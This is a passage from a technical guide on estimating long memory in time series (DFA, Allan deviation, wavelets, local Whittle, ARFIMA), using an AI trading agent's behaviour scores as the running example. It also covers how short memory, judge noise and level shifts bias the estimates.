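| Profile minus line | −0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.7 | 0.1 | −0.8 | 1.3 | −0.6 |

The mean of the squared differences in the last row is 0.575 for the first window and 0.675 for the second. They average 0.625, so F(4) = 0.79. Fitting one line to all eight values of the profile gives a mean square of 1.50, so F(8) = 1.22. The slope between these two points is

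α = log(1.22/0.79) / log(8/4) = 0.63

This gives d = 0.13, which is about what independent scores would give, so it isn't good evidence of even weak long memory. For independent scores, the expected mean squares are 0.2 times the variance in windows of four and 0.5 times the variance in windows of eight, and the slope between them is 0.66. The slope drops to 0.51 between windows of 16 and 32. To correct for this, Kantelhardt and colleagues shuffle the scores many times, which destroys any memory, and average F(s) over the shuffled versions. They divide that average by s^0.5 and scale the result so that it levels off at 1 for long windows. Dividing the original F(s) by this curve removes most of the distortion at short windows and leaves the slope at long ones unchanged. Even with this correction, eight scores are too few for a reliable estimate. Rescaled range, applied to the same scores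 and window lengths, gives 0.99.

The three main cases are easier to separate in a long series. When the windows become ten times longer, F(s) grows by a factor of about 3.2 for white noise (independent scores with constant variance), 6.3 for long memory with d = 0.3, and 32 for a random walk. The corresponding slopes are 0.5, 0.8 and 1.5.

An α above 1 indicates that the series is non-stationary, and the evaluator should report it as d = α − 0.5 rather than as a Hurst exponent, which lies between 0 and 1. An α of 1.2, for example, gives a d of 0.7, at which deviations still fade. A running total also produces exponents above 1 (see the previous section), so it is worth checking first that the series is not one. As Kantelhardt notes, DFA with polynomials of order m cannot give an α above m + 1, so a result close to 2 from DFA1 should be rechecked with a higher order.

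### Allan deviation

Allan deviation comes from the study of clocks. A clock's frequency wanders, so the ordinary variance of its readings may keep growing as the record gets longer. According to *Using the Modified Allan Variance for Accurate Estimation of the Hurst Parameter*, David Allan's work in 1966 led the engineering body IEEE to recommend a different measure in 1971. It compares each stretch of the record with the next one instead of with the overall mean.

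The evaluator divides the run into K blocks of τ steps and averages the scores in each block. If the block averages are y(1), y(2) and so on, then

Allan variance = (1 / (2(K − 1))) · Σ (y(k+1) − y(k))², summed from k = 1 to K − 1

The Allan deviation is the square root of the Allan variance. The evaluator repeats the calculation for longer blocks and plots the deviation against τ on logarithmic axes. For the eight scores above, the deviation is 2.05 for single steps, 1.10 for blocks of two and 1.41 for blocks of four, though the last figure is based on only one difference.

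*Spectral analysis and Allan variance calculation in the case of phase noise* (2012) gives the slope of the Allan variance as −1 for white noise, 0 for flicker noise (d = 0.5) and 1 for a random walk. The slopes of the Allan deviation are half of these. For stationary noise, the deviation's slope is H − 1, so a slope of −0.5 means no long memory, while long memory with d = 0.3 gives a slope of −0.2. Some authors report the variance and others the deviation. An evaluator who mistakes the variance for the deviation would take white noise's slope of −1 to mean that H is 0 instead of 0.5.

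Allan deviation is useful for agents because it is in the same units as the score and shows how much an evaluator gains by averaging over more steps. Making blocks ten times longer cuts the Allan deviation by 68% if scores are independent, but by only 37% if d = 0.3. If the curve stops falling at blocks of 200 steps and then rises, averages over longer blocks are no more stable, and the agent's level is changing on that time scale. The curve alone can't show whether the change is a random walk or a trend.

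### Wavelet regression

A wavelet is a short pattern that sums to zero. The evaluator slides it along the series, and at each position multiplies the scores by the pattern and adds up the products. The result, a wavelet coefficient, is large where the scores rise and fall like the pattern. The evaluator then stretches the wavelet to twice its length and repeats the process. For the simplest wavelet, the Haar wavelet, the coefficient is the sum of one block of scores minus the sum of the next. Apart from a scaling factor, this is the difference between block averages used in Allan deviation.

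At each doubling j, the evaluator computes the average squared coefficient. For a series with memory parameter d,

average squared coefficient ∝ 2^(2dj) for large j

If the base-2 logarithm of the wavelet coefficients' variance is plotted against j, the number of times the wavelet's length has doubled, the slope is 2d. Short memory mainly affects the short wavelets, so the evaluator leaves out the first few doublings. This leaves far fewer coefficients, because their number halves with each doubling. A run of 1,000 steps yields about 500 Haar coefficients at the first doubling but only about 15 at the sixth, so points at long scales are noisy and should get less weight in the regression.

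*Estimators of Long-Memory* (Faÿ, Moulines and colleagues, 2008) compares this method with the main frequency-based ones. The method's most useful property is that some wavelets filter out trends. A wavelet with M vanishing moments gives zero for any polynomial of degree up to M − 1. The Haar wavelet has one vanishing moment, so it filters out only a constant level, while a wavelet with two also filters out a straight-line trend. More vanishing moments also extend the method further into the non-stationary range, up to d = M + 0.5. However, wavelets with more vanishing moments are longer, so fewer of them fit into a run.

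Wavelets also suit an agent that is still running, because the evaluator can add coefficients for new steps without changing the existing ones. A Fourier analysis has to start again when new steps arrive, because its frequencies depend on the length of the series.

### Log-periodogram regression

The periodogram measures how strongly a series moves in cycles of each length. For a run of n steps, the evaluator computes it at the frequencies λ(j) = 2πj/n, where the cycle fits exactly j times into the run:

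I(λ) = (1/(2πn)) · |Σ x(t) · e^(−iλt)|², summed from t = 1 to n

The complex exponential combines a sine wave and a cosine wave in one expression. If the drift score rises and falls once every 100 steps in a 1,000-step run, the periodogram peaks at j = 10.

Under long memory the power grows as λ^(−2d) towards low frequencies. Geweke and Porter-Hudak proposed in 1983 to estimate d with an ordinary regression. N'Daam, Katchekpele and Kpanzou (2026), in *Long-Memory Estimation and Fractionally Integrated Modeling of White Maize Prices in Togo*, write it as

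log I(λ(j)) = a − d · log(4 sin²(λ(j)/2)) + error, for j = 1 to m

At low frequencies, 4 sin²(λ/2) is almost equal to λ², so this amounts to fitting a straight line to log power against log frequency and dividing the slope by −2.

The regression uses only the m lowest frequencies, because short memory shapes the rest of the spectrum. A common choice is m = n^0.65, rounded down. For a run of 1,000 steps, that gives 89 frequencies, with cycles from 1,000 steps down to about 11. If a trading agent's mistakes affect its next thirty steps, short memory would still show up within that range, so m should be smaller. But using fewer frequencies makes the estimate noisier.

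Individual periodogram values are extremely erratic, and taking logarithms exaggerates the very small ones. Faÿ and colleagues describe summing three or four neighboring values before taking the logarithm as a partial remedy.

### Local Whittle, plain and exact

The local Whittle estimator uses the same m periodogram values without taking their logarithms one by one. Künsch proposed it in 1987, and Robinson worked out its properties in 1995. The evaluator chooses the d that minimizes

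R(d) = log[(1/m) · Σ λ(j)^(2d) · I(λ(j))] − (2d/m) · Σ log λ(j)

In this formula, multiplying each periodogram value by λ^(2d) cancels the growth in power that a memory parameter of d would cause. With the right d, the corrected values do not tend to rise or fall with frequency. Apart from a constant, R(d) is the logarithm of the ratio of their arithmetic mean to their geometric mean. This ratio is smallest when the values are as equal as possible, so the estimate is the d that makes the low end of the corrected spectrum flattest.

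The function has a single minimum, so a computer finds it quickly. For stationary series, the method is also more precise than log-periodogram regression with the same m. But it fails in the range that would matter most to an overseer. Shimotsu and Phillips (2005) explain in *Exact local Whittle estimation of fractional integration* that the usual error formula breaks down at d = 0.75, and that the estimate tends towards 1 for any true d above 1. In their simulations with a true d of 1.3 and 500 values, the estimates averaged 1.09.

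Their exact version corrects the series itself and not its periodogram. For each candidate d, the evaluator applies fractional differencing to the scores, computes the periodogram of the result, and puts it into R(d) in place of λ^(2d) · I(λ). If the candidate is right, differencing leaves only short memory. The weights on past values come from a simple recurrence:

π(0) = 1, π(k) = π(k − 1) · (k − 1 − d)/k

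With d = 0.3, each new value is the current score minus 0.3 times the previous score, 0.105 times the one before that, 0.0595 times the one before that, and so on back to the start of the run. In the same simulations, the exact version averaged 1.30. The exact version works for both stationary and non-stationary series, provided the range of candidate values of d is no wider than 4.5.

The exact estimator treats the level of the series as known and equal to zero, which can cause large errors. *Semiparametric Estimation of Fractional Integration* (Blevins, 2025) shows this with monthly US industrial production from 1957 to 1997. The exact estimator gives a d of 0.10, which would mean almost no memory, while estimators that handle an unknown level give about 1.3. The function R(d) had two minima for this series, and the lower one was spurious.

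Subtracting the average doesn't fully solve the problem either, because a non-stationary series has no stable average. Shimotsu's two-step version subtracts the sample mean when the candidate d is at most 0.5, the first observation when it is at least 0.75, and a blend of the two in between. It starts from a rough estimate made with a tapered series, one that fades to zero at both ends. Tapering helps because the periodogram treats the run as if it repeated forever, which creates a false jump when an agent's score ends far from where it began. The two-step version is valid for d between −0.5 and 2. Blevins recommends the exact methods when the likely range of d is uncertain, but not the two-step version for strongly anti-persistent series. The two-step version is a sensible default for agent scores, since nobody knows in advance whether they are stationary.

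### Full ARFIMA models

The methods so far treat short memory as a nuisance and try to avoid it by using only long windows or low frequencies. An ARFIMA(p, d, q) model describes both kinds of memory. The simplest version that does this, ARFIMA(1, d, 0), has two stages:

u(t) = (1 − B)^d · (x(t) − μ)

u(t) = φ · u(t − 1) + ε(t)

Here B shifts the series back one step, and (1 − B)^d is fractional differencing. Differencing leaves an AR(1) series. In the general model, the second equation includes p past values of u and q past shocks.

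The evaluator chooses p and q, then uses maximum likelihood to find the values of d, φ and the other parameters that make the observed scores most probable. They then fit the same model with d fixed at 0 and compare the two, often using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). BIC measures how well a model fits the data, with a penalty for each extra parameter, so the evaluator selects the long-memory model only if it fits clearly better.

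Research on walking shows why such a comparison is useful. For decades, researchers have used DFA to argue that the slight variations between strides have long memory, but a short-memory process can produce the same exponents. For example, if a walker corrects each error on the next stride and then forgets it, α falls below 0.5 without any long-range dependence. An agent that overspends at one step and compensates at the next would create the same problem for DFA. *Persistent and anti-persistent stride-to-stride fluctuations* (Terrier, 2026) fitted eight models to walking data from 70 people, and the long-memory models clearly fit best, but the DFA exponents were still 0.25 to 0.34 higher than the fitted values of d + 0.5. Terrier attributes the gap partly to short memory, which DFA mixes in with long memory, and partly to maximum likelihood, which tends to underestimate d in short series.

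An ARFIMA model is not always the best description of a series with long memory. N'Daam and colleagues studied 258 months of maize prices in six markets in Togo, using log-periodogram regression, both local Whittle methods and wavelets. They found long-range dependence in every market, but in some of them a conventional model without fractional differencing had a better BIC. Those models included ordinary differencing and seasonal terms, which can reproduce much of the effect of a fractional d over a few hundred observations.

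A full model has the advantage of using the whole series, not just its slowest movements. In simulations of an idealized long-memory process, *whittlehurst* (2025) found that methods based on a complete model had the lowest errors, while DFA and rescaled range were biased. But the model has to be right. If the trading agent's short memory needs three autoregressive terms and the evaluator allows one, the estimate of d will also reflect the short memory that the model leaves out.

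### Converting between the outputs

All the slopes are simple functions of d, so an evaluator can convert them to the same scale and compare them. The table gives the values that each method approaches in a long series.

| Slope | In terms of d | White noise | Long memory, d = 0.3 | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| log(R/S) against log window length | d + 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| log F(s) in DFA against log window length | d + 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
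| log Allan deviation against log block length | d − 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| log₂ of average squared wavelet coefficient, per doubling | 2d | 0 | 0.6 | 2 |
| log power against log frequency | −2d | 0 | −0.6 | −2 |

Rescaled range does not follow the pattern for a random walk. The standard deviation within a window also grows with the window's length, so dividing the range by it removes part of the growth, and the slope never gets far above 1.

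Converting to or from H needs more care because there are two conventions, both given by Faÿ and colleagues. For fractional Gaussian noise, a standard stationary model of long memory, d = H − 0.5. Fractional Brownian motion is the running total of that noise and is described by the same H, but its d = H + 0.5. An ordinary random walk has an H of 0.5 under the second convention, the same value that independent noise has under the first. A report that an agent's scores have "H = 0.5" could therefore mean that its deviations vanish at once or that they never fade, an ambiguity that reporting d avoids. According to *On the relationship between the Hurst exponent, the ratio of the mean* (2015), the relation between H and the spectrum also differs between types of noise.

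Once the results are on one scale, they can be checked against each other. *Comparison of detrending methods for fluctuation analysis* (2008) recommends accepting long-term correlations only if at least two independent methods agree, after averaging the data over blocks longer than any short-term correlation. Log-periodogram regression and local Whittle use the same periodogram values, so agreement between them adds little. For an agent's scores, a better combination would be the two-step exact local Whittle estimator, a DFA plot to look for bends, and an ARFIMA model to test whether short memory is enough to explain the data. A moving mean can distort the results of all three, so their agreement does not rule one out.

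| Method | Tuning choice | Valid range of d | Known weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled range | Window lengths | −0.5 to 0.5 | Short memory raises the slope |
| Lo's test | Number of lags, q | Tests for long memory but does not estimate d | The result can depend on q |
| DFA of order m | Window lengths and m | −0.5 to m + 0.5 | Short memory bends the plot, and short windows raise the slope |
| Allan deviation | Block lengths | −0.5 to 1.5 | Few differences at long blocks |
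| Wavelet regression | Wavelet and range of scales | Up to M + 0.5, for M vanishing moments | Few coefficients at long scales |
| Log-periodogram regression | Number of frequencies, m | −0.5 to about 0.75 | Noisier than local Whittle |
| Local Whittle | Number of frequencies, m | −0.5 to 1, with the usual error formula only up to 0.75 | Tends towards 1 for any larger d |
| Exact local Whittle | Number of frequencies, m, and search range | Any, within a search range of 4.5 | Can fail badly if the level is unknown |
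| Two-step exact local Whittle | Number of frequencies, m, and first-step estimator | −0.5 to 2 | Persistent short memory raises the estimate |
| ARFIMA(p, d, q) | p and q | −0.5 to 0.5, after ordinary differencing if necessary | The wrong p or q distorts d |

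## How far the estimates can be trusted on short runs

The estimators in the previous section approach the true d only as the run gets longer. On a run of a few hundred steps, chance alone can move an estimate by 0.2. Short memory and noise in the scores can shift it further. Each biases the estimate in a consistent direction, so averaging over more runs doesn't cancel this error.

### Standard errors

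Hualde and Nielsen (2022), in *Fractional integration and cointegration*, give the large-sample standard errors of the two main frequency-based methods. If m is the number of low frequencies used, they are

local Whittle: 1/(2√m)

log-periodogram regression: π/√(24m)

The length of the run, n, affects the precision of an estimate only through m, the number of frequencies used. Log-periodogram regression needs about 1.6 times as many frequencies as local Whittle to reach the same precision. The table uses m = n^0.65, except for the shortest run, where m is the square root of n.

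| Steps | m | Local Whittle | Log-periodogram | Local Whittle, corrected for small m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| 200 | 31 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 89 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 398 | 0.025 | 0.032 | 0.026 |

The last column corrects the simple formulas, which understate the standard deviation of the estimates when m is small. Both methods measure a slope against the logarithm of frequency, and the simple formulas assume that these logarithms have a variance of 1. For the ten lowest frequencies the variance is only 0.48, which makes the slope estimate less precise. In Blevins's simulations with 500 values and m = 56, local Whittle estimates had a standard deviation of 0.078, which is closer to the corrected formula's 0.075 than to the simple formula's 0.067.

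With 100 steps, an evaluator can tell independent scores from a random walk, since d = 0 and d = 1 are more than four standard errors apart, but can't reliably tell short memory from long memory. If the trading agent's true d is 0.3, a test at the usual 5% level would detect long memory less than half the time by the simple formula, and about a quarter of the time by the corrected one.

With 200 steps, an estimate of d = 0.3 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.12 to 0.48 by the simple formula. The interval excludes 0 but covers most of the range of stationary long memory, which runs from 0 to 0.5. When two agents are compared, both estimates contain error, so they would have to differ by about 0.25 for the difference to be significant.

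With 10,000 steps, the interval around 0.3 shrinks to between 0.25 and 0.35, which is narrow enough to rank agents whose memory differs by 0.1. Halving the standard error requires four times as many frequencies, which under the n^0.65 rule means more than eight times as many steps.

A full ARFIMA model uses every frequency, so its standard error depends on the number of steps, n, rather than on m. If the evaluator knows that the series has no short memory, the standard error of d is about 0.78/√n, or 0.055 for 200 steps. Usually the evaluator also has to estimate φ, which accounts for some of the same correlations as d. When φ is 0.43, the standard error of d rises to about 2/√n, or 0.14 for 200 steps. Local Whittle has a smaller standard error on such a run, but the short memory would raise its estimate of d by about 0.12.

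### Short memory that looks like long memory

That bias becomes severe when short memory is strong. In an AR(1) series with φ = 0.9, the true d is 0, and less than 1% of a deviation remains after 44 steps. The series' spectral power rises with cycle length and levels off only for cycles longer than about 60 steps. A 100-step run has only one usable frequency in that flat range. At the other frequencies, power is still rising steeply, as it would under long memory.

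The next table shows what log-periodogram regression would report on average for this series, calculated from its spectrum.

| Steps | m | Average estimate of d (true value 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.74 |
| 200 | 31 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 89 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 31 | 0.25 |
| 10,000 | 398 | 0.27 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.04 |

The estimate of 0.27 from 10,000 steps could be the most misleading, because its standard error of 0.03 makes it look like overwhelming evidence of long memory. Reducing m from 398 to 100 removes most of the bias but doubles the standard error.

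Blevins confirmed the problem in simulations of 10,000 series per setting. With φ = 0.8 and a true d of 0, local Whittle estimates averaged 0.41 for series of 500 values and 0.50 for series of 250. The five other local Whittle variants Blevins tested did no better, averaging between 0.41 and 0.50 at 500 values. The bias was only about 0.1 with φ = 0.5.

The bias also depends on the form of the short memory. Blevins tried a moving-average series, in which each shock affects only the current value and the next one. Even with a coefficient of 0.8, the bias of the exact local Whittle estimator was only 0.015. A trading agent that overspends and then makes one related mistake would therefore add little bias. Influences that fade gradually over tens of steps, such as a discouraging article that stays in the context window until newer text displaces it, distort the estimates more.

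No estimator can fully distinguish long memory from strong short-range dependence in a short run. As Hualde and Nielsen point out, an AR(1) series with φ = 1 is identical to a series with d = 1, since both are random walks. When φ is close to 1, a short run of the AR(1) series looks almost the same as a short run of the series with d = 1.

### Noise in the scores

Measurement noise pulls the estimate of H towards 0.5. If a judge model's errors are independent from step to step, they add the same power at every frequency. The slow cycles of a long-memory series are strong enough to remain visible, but the noise hides the weaker, faster ones, so the spectrum looks flatter than it should.

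Suppose the trading agent's true d is 0.3 and the judge's errors make up half the variance of its score. Log-periodogram regression would give about 0.19 on average from 200 steps with m = 31, and just under 0.25 from 10,000 steps with m = 398. The bias shrinks slowly as runs get longer, and in theory it vanishes in an infinitely long run because the slowest cycles eventually dominate.

Having the judge score each step several times and averaging the scores would reduce the noise, if the judge's errors differ between attempts. It would also show how large the noise is. Without that information, a low d could mean either that the agent forgets quickly or that the judge is unreliable.

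Short memory and noise can occur together, and their biases may partly cancel. An estimate can then look reasonable although neither problem is small.

### Too few window sizes

DFA has a further problem on short runs because it needs windows of very different lengths. Kantelhardt limits windows to a quarter of the series, which is 25 steps in a 100-step run. Small windows are also unreliable. For independent scores, the slope between windows of 4 and 25 steps is 0.58 instead of 0.5. Starting at 8 steps lowers the slope to 0.53, but the longest window is then only about three times the shortest.

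*Precision in Brief* (Mangalam and Likens, 2025) mentions a still stricter recommendation, to use windows from 8 steps to a tenth of the series. A 1,000-step run would then have windows of 8 to 100 steps, while a 100-step run would have windows of 8 to 10, which is almost no range. Adding more window sizes within the range makes the plot look smoother but adds little information, because every point is computed from the same scores. For the same reason, ordinary regression software reports too small a standard error for the slope. The language-model study that used windows of 4 to 32 tokens covered only an eightfold range.

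### DFA and the Bayesian alternative

Mangalam and Likens compared DFA with the Hurst-Kolmogorov method, a Bayesian estimator from hydrology that assumes the scores are fractional Gaussian noise. Under that assumption, each value of H determines the correlation between the scores at any two steps, so one can calculate how probable the observed scores would be under that H. The method starts by treating every H between 0 and 1 as equally likely, updates those probabilities with the data, and takes the median of the resulting distribution as its estimate.

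Mangalam and Likens simulated 1,000 series for every combination of six lengths, from 32 to 1,024 values, and nine values of H, from 0.1 to 0.9. They then added noise, short-range correlation, cycles or trends of increasing size. For series of 64 values or fewer, the Bayesian method was consistently more accurate than DFA1 or DFA2. It gave reasonable estimates for persistent series (H above 0.5) from as few as 64 values, whereas they put the minimum for DFA at around 500.

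White noise lowered both the DFA1 and Bayesian estimates of H for persistent series. When the noise was heavy, DFA1 came closer to the true H than the Bayesian method did, partly because DFA1 tends to overestimate H, which offset the effect of the noise. DFA2 overestimated H in short series but did better than the other two methods in some heavily contaminated series of 256 values or more, including ones with trends.

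The test of short-range correlation is much less informative. The autoregressive coefficient in *Precision in Brief* was only 0.1, so the correlation it produces almost disappears after two steps. The equation printed for the added series also includes fractional differencing with d = 0.25, which gives the series long memory, with H = 0.75. Both methods overestimated H when the true value was below 0.7 and underestimated it when it was higher, as one would expect after mixing in a series with H = 0.75. The results therefore don't show how either method would perform on an AR(1) series with φ = 0.9.

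The Bayesian method probably does badly on a series that has strong short memory or is non-stationary. Its estimates are precise because it assumes that one parameter, H, explains all the correlations, including those between neighboring steps. An AR(1) series with φ = 0.43 has the same correlation at lag 1 as fractional Gaussian noise with H = 0.76. For that AR(1) series, the method would probably report an H near 0.76 with a narrow interval, although the series has no long memory. The method also can't identify a random walk, because it considers only values of H between 0 and 1. It may be useful for a short run of agent scores, but only after other evidence has made strong short memory and non-stationarity unlikely.

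### The dispute over human response times

Psychologists have argued over this problem using data much like an agent's trajectory. *Cognitive Emissions of 1/f Noise* (Gilden, 2001) analyzes an experiment in which six people each judged 1,056 times whether a rotated letter was mirror-reversed. The letter's angle explained only about 10% of the variation in each person's response times. Gilden analyzed the remaining variation, which researchers usually treat as random error, in trial order and found that its power increased towards slow cycles lasting hundreds of trials.

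The spectrum was not a straight line on logarithmic axes, so Gilden fitted a mixture of white noise and a long-memory series. In the best fit, the spectral power of the long-memory part was proportional to 1/f^0.7, where f is frequency, which corresponds to d = 0.35. This part made up 20% of the leftover variance. Gilden attributed it to a memory process involved in forming mental representations.

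Wagenmakers, Farrell and Ratcliff replied in 2004 that researchers have to test a claim of long memory against a short-memory alternative. They fitted ARMA models, which have only short memory, alongside ARFIMA models, and argued that a mixture of a few short-memory processes could also explain such data. Thornton and Gilden answered in 2005 with a method that compares the whole spectrum under the two hypotheses, and they again favored long memory. In 2006, Farrell, Wagenmakers and Ratcliff questioned whether 1/f noise was as common in human cognition as its proponents believed.

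It is hard to tell long memory from short memory plus noise with only 1,056 trials. If the long-memory part of Gilden's fit follows the simplest fractional model, the autocorrelation of the leftover response times is 0.108 at lag 1, 0.055 at lag 10 and 0.027 at lag 100. If instead 10% of the variance comes from an AR(1) series with φ = 0.95 and the rest is white noise, the autocorrelations at those lags are 0.095, 0.060 and 0.001. The sampling error of each is about 0.03 for one person, so we can't tell the two explanations apart at any of these lags. Averaging over all six people reduces the error to about 0.013. The difference at lag 100 is then two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

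Terrier compared eight models of walking using the approach that Wagenmakers and colleagues had proposed, converting the models' BIC scores into weights that add up to 1. For people walking without a metronome, the long-memory models together received a weight of 0.66 with 600 strides, 0.74 with 1,200 and 0.84 with 2,000. The average estimate of d rose from 0.17 to 0.23 and then 0.25. More data strengthened the case for long memory, but the short-memory models still had a weight of 0.16 at 2,000 strides. In 256-stride series, Terrier found that the models could not reliably separate even different forms of short memory.

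How much it matters to an overseer whether a run has long memory or only a mix of short-memory influences depends largely on how far ahead they need to predict. A few short-memory influences that last 5, 30 and 150 steps can look like long memory throughout a 1,000-step run. The two descriptions would then give similar forecasts for the next 50 steps but different ones for several thousand steps later, when the short-memory influences will have died out.

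### Pooling runs of the same task

Evaluators can rerun an agent, so they can reduce chance error much more easily than Gilden could. Suppose they run the trading agent 20 times for 200 steps each, estimate d separately for every run, and average the results. With m = 31, the corrected standard error falls from 0.11 to 0.024, about the same as for a single run of 10,000 steps.

Pooling short runs doesn't reduce bias, and it adds no information about cycles too slow to appear in a single run. For an AR(1) series with φ = 0.9, the average estimate would still be about 0.73, but pooling would make its standard error only 0.03. If the main concern is mistaking short memory for long memory, a few long runs are more useful than many short ones.

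Pooling also assumes that the runs share the same d. If half have d = 0 and half have d = 0.4, the average of 0.2 describes none of them. The spread of the estimates can reveal such a mix. With 200 steps and m = 31, the estimates should have a standard deviation of about 0.11 if the agents are identical, and about 0.23 in this mixed group.

The runs must also be independent. If every run gets the same news articles in the same order, the articles may push all the agents' scores up and down together, and the estimates will tend to err in the same direction. A correlation of just 0.2 between the runs' estimates would raise the standard error of their average from 0.024 to 0.052. Evaluators can vary the articles between runs, or subtract the average score across runs from each run's score at each step. Subtracting the average also removes any drift the runs share, so evaluators then have to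 examine the average separately.

Selection is also a problem. An agent that goes bankrupt or gets stuck may produce a short run, so an evaluator who keeps only long runs will mostly study agents that behaved well.

A mixed-effects model can account for some runs being more alike than others. Terrier had 206 stretches of 600 strides from ten walkers and gave each walker a separate baseline instead of treating the stretches as independent. An evaluator with several runs on each of ten tasks could give each task its own baseline.

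### Simulated intervals and surrogates

The standard-error formulas assume idealized series. Blevins found that occasional extreme values and changing volatility made little difference to the estimates. But an agent's scores may also have a floor, include many exact zeros and come from a noisy judge, and the formulas don't account for the combined effect of these on a 200-step run. An evaluator can estimate that effect by fitting a model to the scores, generating a thousand artificial runs with the same length, limits and amount of judge noise, and applying the whole estimation procedure to each one. The spread of the resulting estimates gives a more realistic confidence interval, and the difference between their average and the d used in the simulation shows the bias.

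A surrogate test uses artificial series to check whether something simpler than long memory could have produced the estimate. The easiest surrogate is the agent's own scores in shuffled order, as in the correction for DFA. If the real estimate is higher than 95% of those from shuffled copies, the scores are probably not independent. A series with strong short memory would also pass this test, so passing it isn't evidence of long memory.

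To test for long memory, the evaluator needs to compare the run's estimate with estimates from short-memory surrogates, which are new series simulated from a short-memory model fitted to the scores. Suppose a 1,000-step run gives an estimate of 0.3 with m = 31. If an AR(1) model with φ = 0.43 fits the scores, the surrogate estimates will average close to 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.11 for local Whittle, so 0.3 would be unusually high. If the best fit has φ = 0.9, they will average about 0.25, and short memory alone could easily produce 0.3.

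The result therefore depends on which short-memory models the evaluator considers. An AR(1) model may be too simple, in which case rejecting it shows only that the short memory is more complicated. A model with enough terms can imitate long memory over any finite run, so the test would never reject it. A reasonable compromise is to choose the number of terms by BIC, using a rule fixed before looking at d. Phase-randomized surrogates, which researchers often use to test for nonlinearity, do not help because they keep the original series' spectrum and therefore its apparent d.

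### When estimators agree

Disagreement between estimators can reveal a problem that a single estimate would not. Blevins applied six local Whittle methods to French inflation from 1955 to 2025 and got estimates of d from 0.12 to 0.80. Level shifts in the series had inflated some of these estimates. The next section covers level shifts.

Different estimators can agree closely on a wrong answer, because short memory biased all of Blevins's estimators by similar amounts. Fitting an ARFIMA model is a better check, but its results can depend on the software settings. In Terrier's checks, restarting the fitting procedure from more starting points raised the share of series classified as long memory by 13.7 percentage points, because the procedure had missed the best fit for some series when it used fewer starting points.

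Varying m is a more direct check. Blevins suggests trying powers of n from 0.5 to 0.8, which for a 1,000-step run means values of m from 31 to 251. If the series has true long memory and little else, the estimates should stay roughly level. For an AR(1) series with φ = 0.9, the average log-periodogram estimate falls from 0.53 at m = 89 to 0.25 at m = 31, and would keep falling if the run were long enough to include lower frequencies. Noise in the scores makes the estimate rise as m gets smaller. On a 200-step run, reducing m from 31 to 14 raises the corrected standard error of local Whittle from 0.11 to about 0.18, so chance could easily change the estimate by that much.

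## Trends, shifts and cycles that look like long memory

If an agent's average score changes during a run, most of these estimators will indicate long memory, even if the scores are otherwise independent. Statisticians call this spurious long memory. It can come from the drift that the evaluator is looking for, unlike the errors caused by short memory or a noisy judge.

### A single shift in the middle of a run

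Suppose the trading agent's scores are independent noise with a variance of 1 around a constant mean for 500 steps. The mean then rises by one standard deviation and stays there for another 500. The whole run has a variance of about 1.25, because each half's mean is 0.5 away from the overall mean, which adds 0.5² = 0.25.

Two neighboring scores almost always come from the same half. Apart from noise, both are then 0.5 above the overall mean or both 0.5 below it, so the product of their deviations averages 0.25. Dividing by the overall variance of 1.25 gives a sample autocorrelation at lag 1 of about 0.2.

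The average autocorrelation is almost the same at every short lag. For a run of n steps, the average at lag k is about 0.2 · (1 − 3k/n), which gives 0.19 at lag 10 and 0.14 at lag 100. In an AR(1) series with a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.2, the autocorrelation falls to 0.04 by lag 2. An evaluator who looks at the first hundred lags would see correlations that decay slowly, as in a long-memory series.

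The shift also makes the periodogram misleading. It adds about 101 times the noise power at the lowest frequency and 11 times at the third lowest, but less than the noise power from about the tenth onward. It adds nothing at even-numbered frequencies, because each half of the run then contains a whole number of cycles. The true d is 0, but log-periodogram regression gives an average estimate of 0.79 from the 10 lowest frequencies, 0.44 from the lowest 31 and 0.23 from the lowest 89.

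### Trends, rare shifts and changing regimes

*The Hurst effect under trends* (Bhattacharya, Gupta and Waymire, 1983), a hydrology paper, gave the first general proof that a trend can look like long memory. It added a small trend of the form c(m + t)^β to a short-memory series, where t is the step number. If β is between −1/2 and 0, the Hurst exponent H is exactly 1 + β, so β = −0.2 gives an H of 0.8. Such a trend flattens out over time, so an agent that starts a run erratically and slowly settles down could appear to have long memory. If β is above 0, the trend keeps growing and H is 1.

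In *Long Memory and Structural Change*, Diebold and Inoue (1999) showed that a series with random shifts looks like it has memory parameter d if the chance of a shift at each step is proportional to n^(2d−2), where n is the length of the series. For d = 0.5, this means about the same number of shifts in every series, whatever its length. They use the formula to work out when shifts are likely to be mistaken for long memory, which is when a series contains only a few of them. They don't assume that real shifts become rarer in longer series.

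Their simulations include a series that switches between two levels one standard deviation apart, with a 1% chance of switching at each step. This series has short memory, but a test at the nominal 5% level rejected d = 0 in 62% of 200-step runs and 98% of 1,000-step runs. The test rejects somewhat too often at 200 steps, where it also rejected d = 0 in about 14% of runs with almost no shifts. When the chance of switching was 5%, the rejection rate fell from 48% at 200 steps to 17% at 4,000, because a long run contains enough switches to show that the level keeps returning. An agent that alternates between a careful mode and a careless one every hundred steps on average would therefore be much easier to mistake for one with long memory than an agent that alternates every twenty.

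Mikosch and Stărică (2004) showed in *Nonstationarities in Financial Time Series, the Long-Range Dependence, and the IGARCH Effects* that changes in the underlying level of volatility could produce the long-memory pattern that financial researchers had often reported in the size of daily price changes. In a companion paper, *Is it really long memory we see in financial returns?*, they point out that most of the evidence for long memory came from series covering decades, which include crises such as the 1970s oil shock. They also cite a study of weekly New York Stock Exchange returns in which a standard model put the persistence of volatility at 0.96 per week, so that 12% of a shock would remain after a year. When the model allowed the level of volatility to change, persistence fell to 0.4, and almost nothing would remain after a month.

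These results don't prove that long memory in finance is always spurious. *Occasional structural breaks and long memory* fitted a long-memory model and a model with occasional shifts to the size of daily movements in the S&P 500 share index, and the model with shifts fitted only marginally better.

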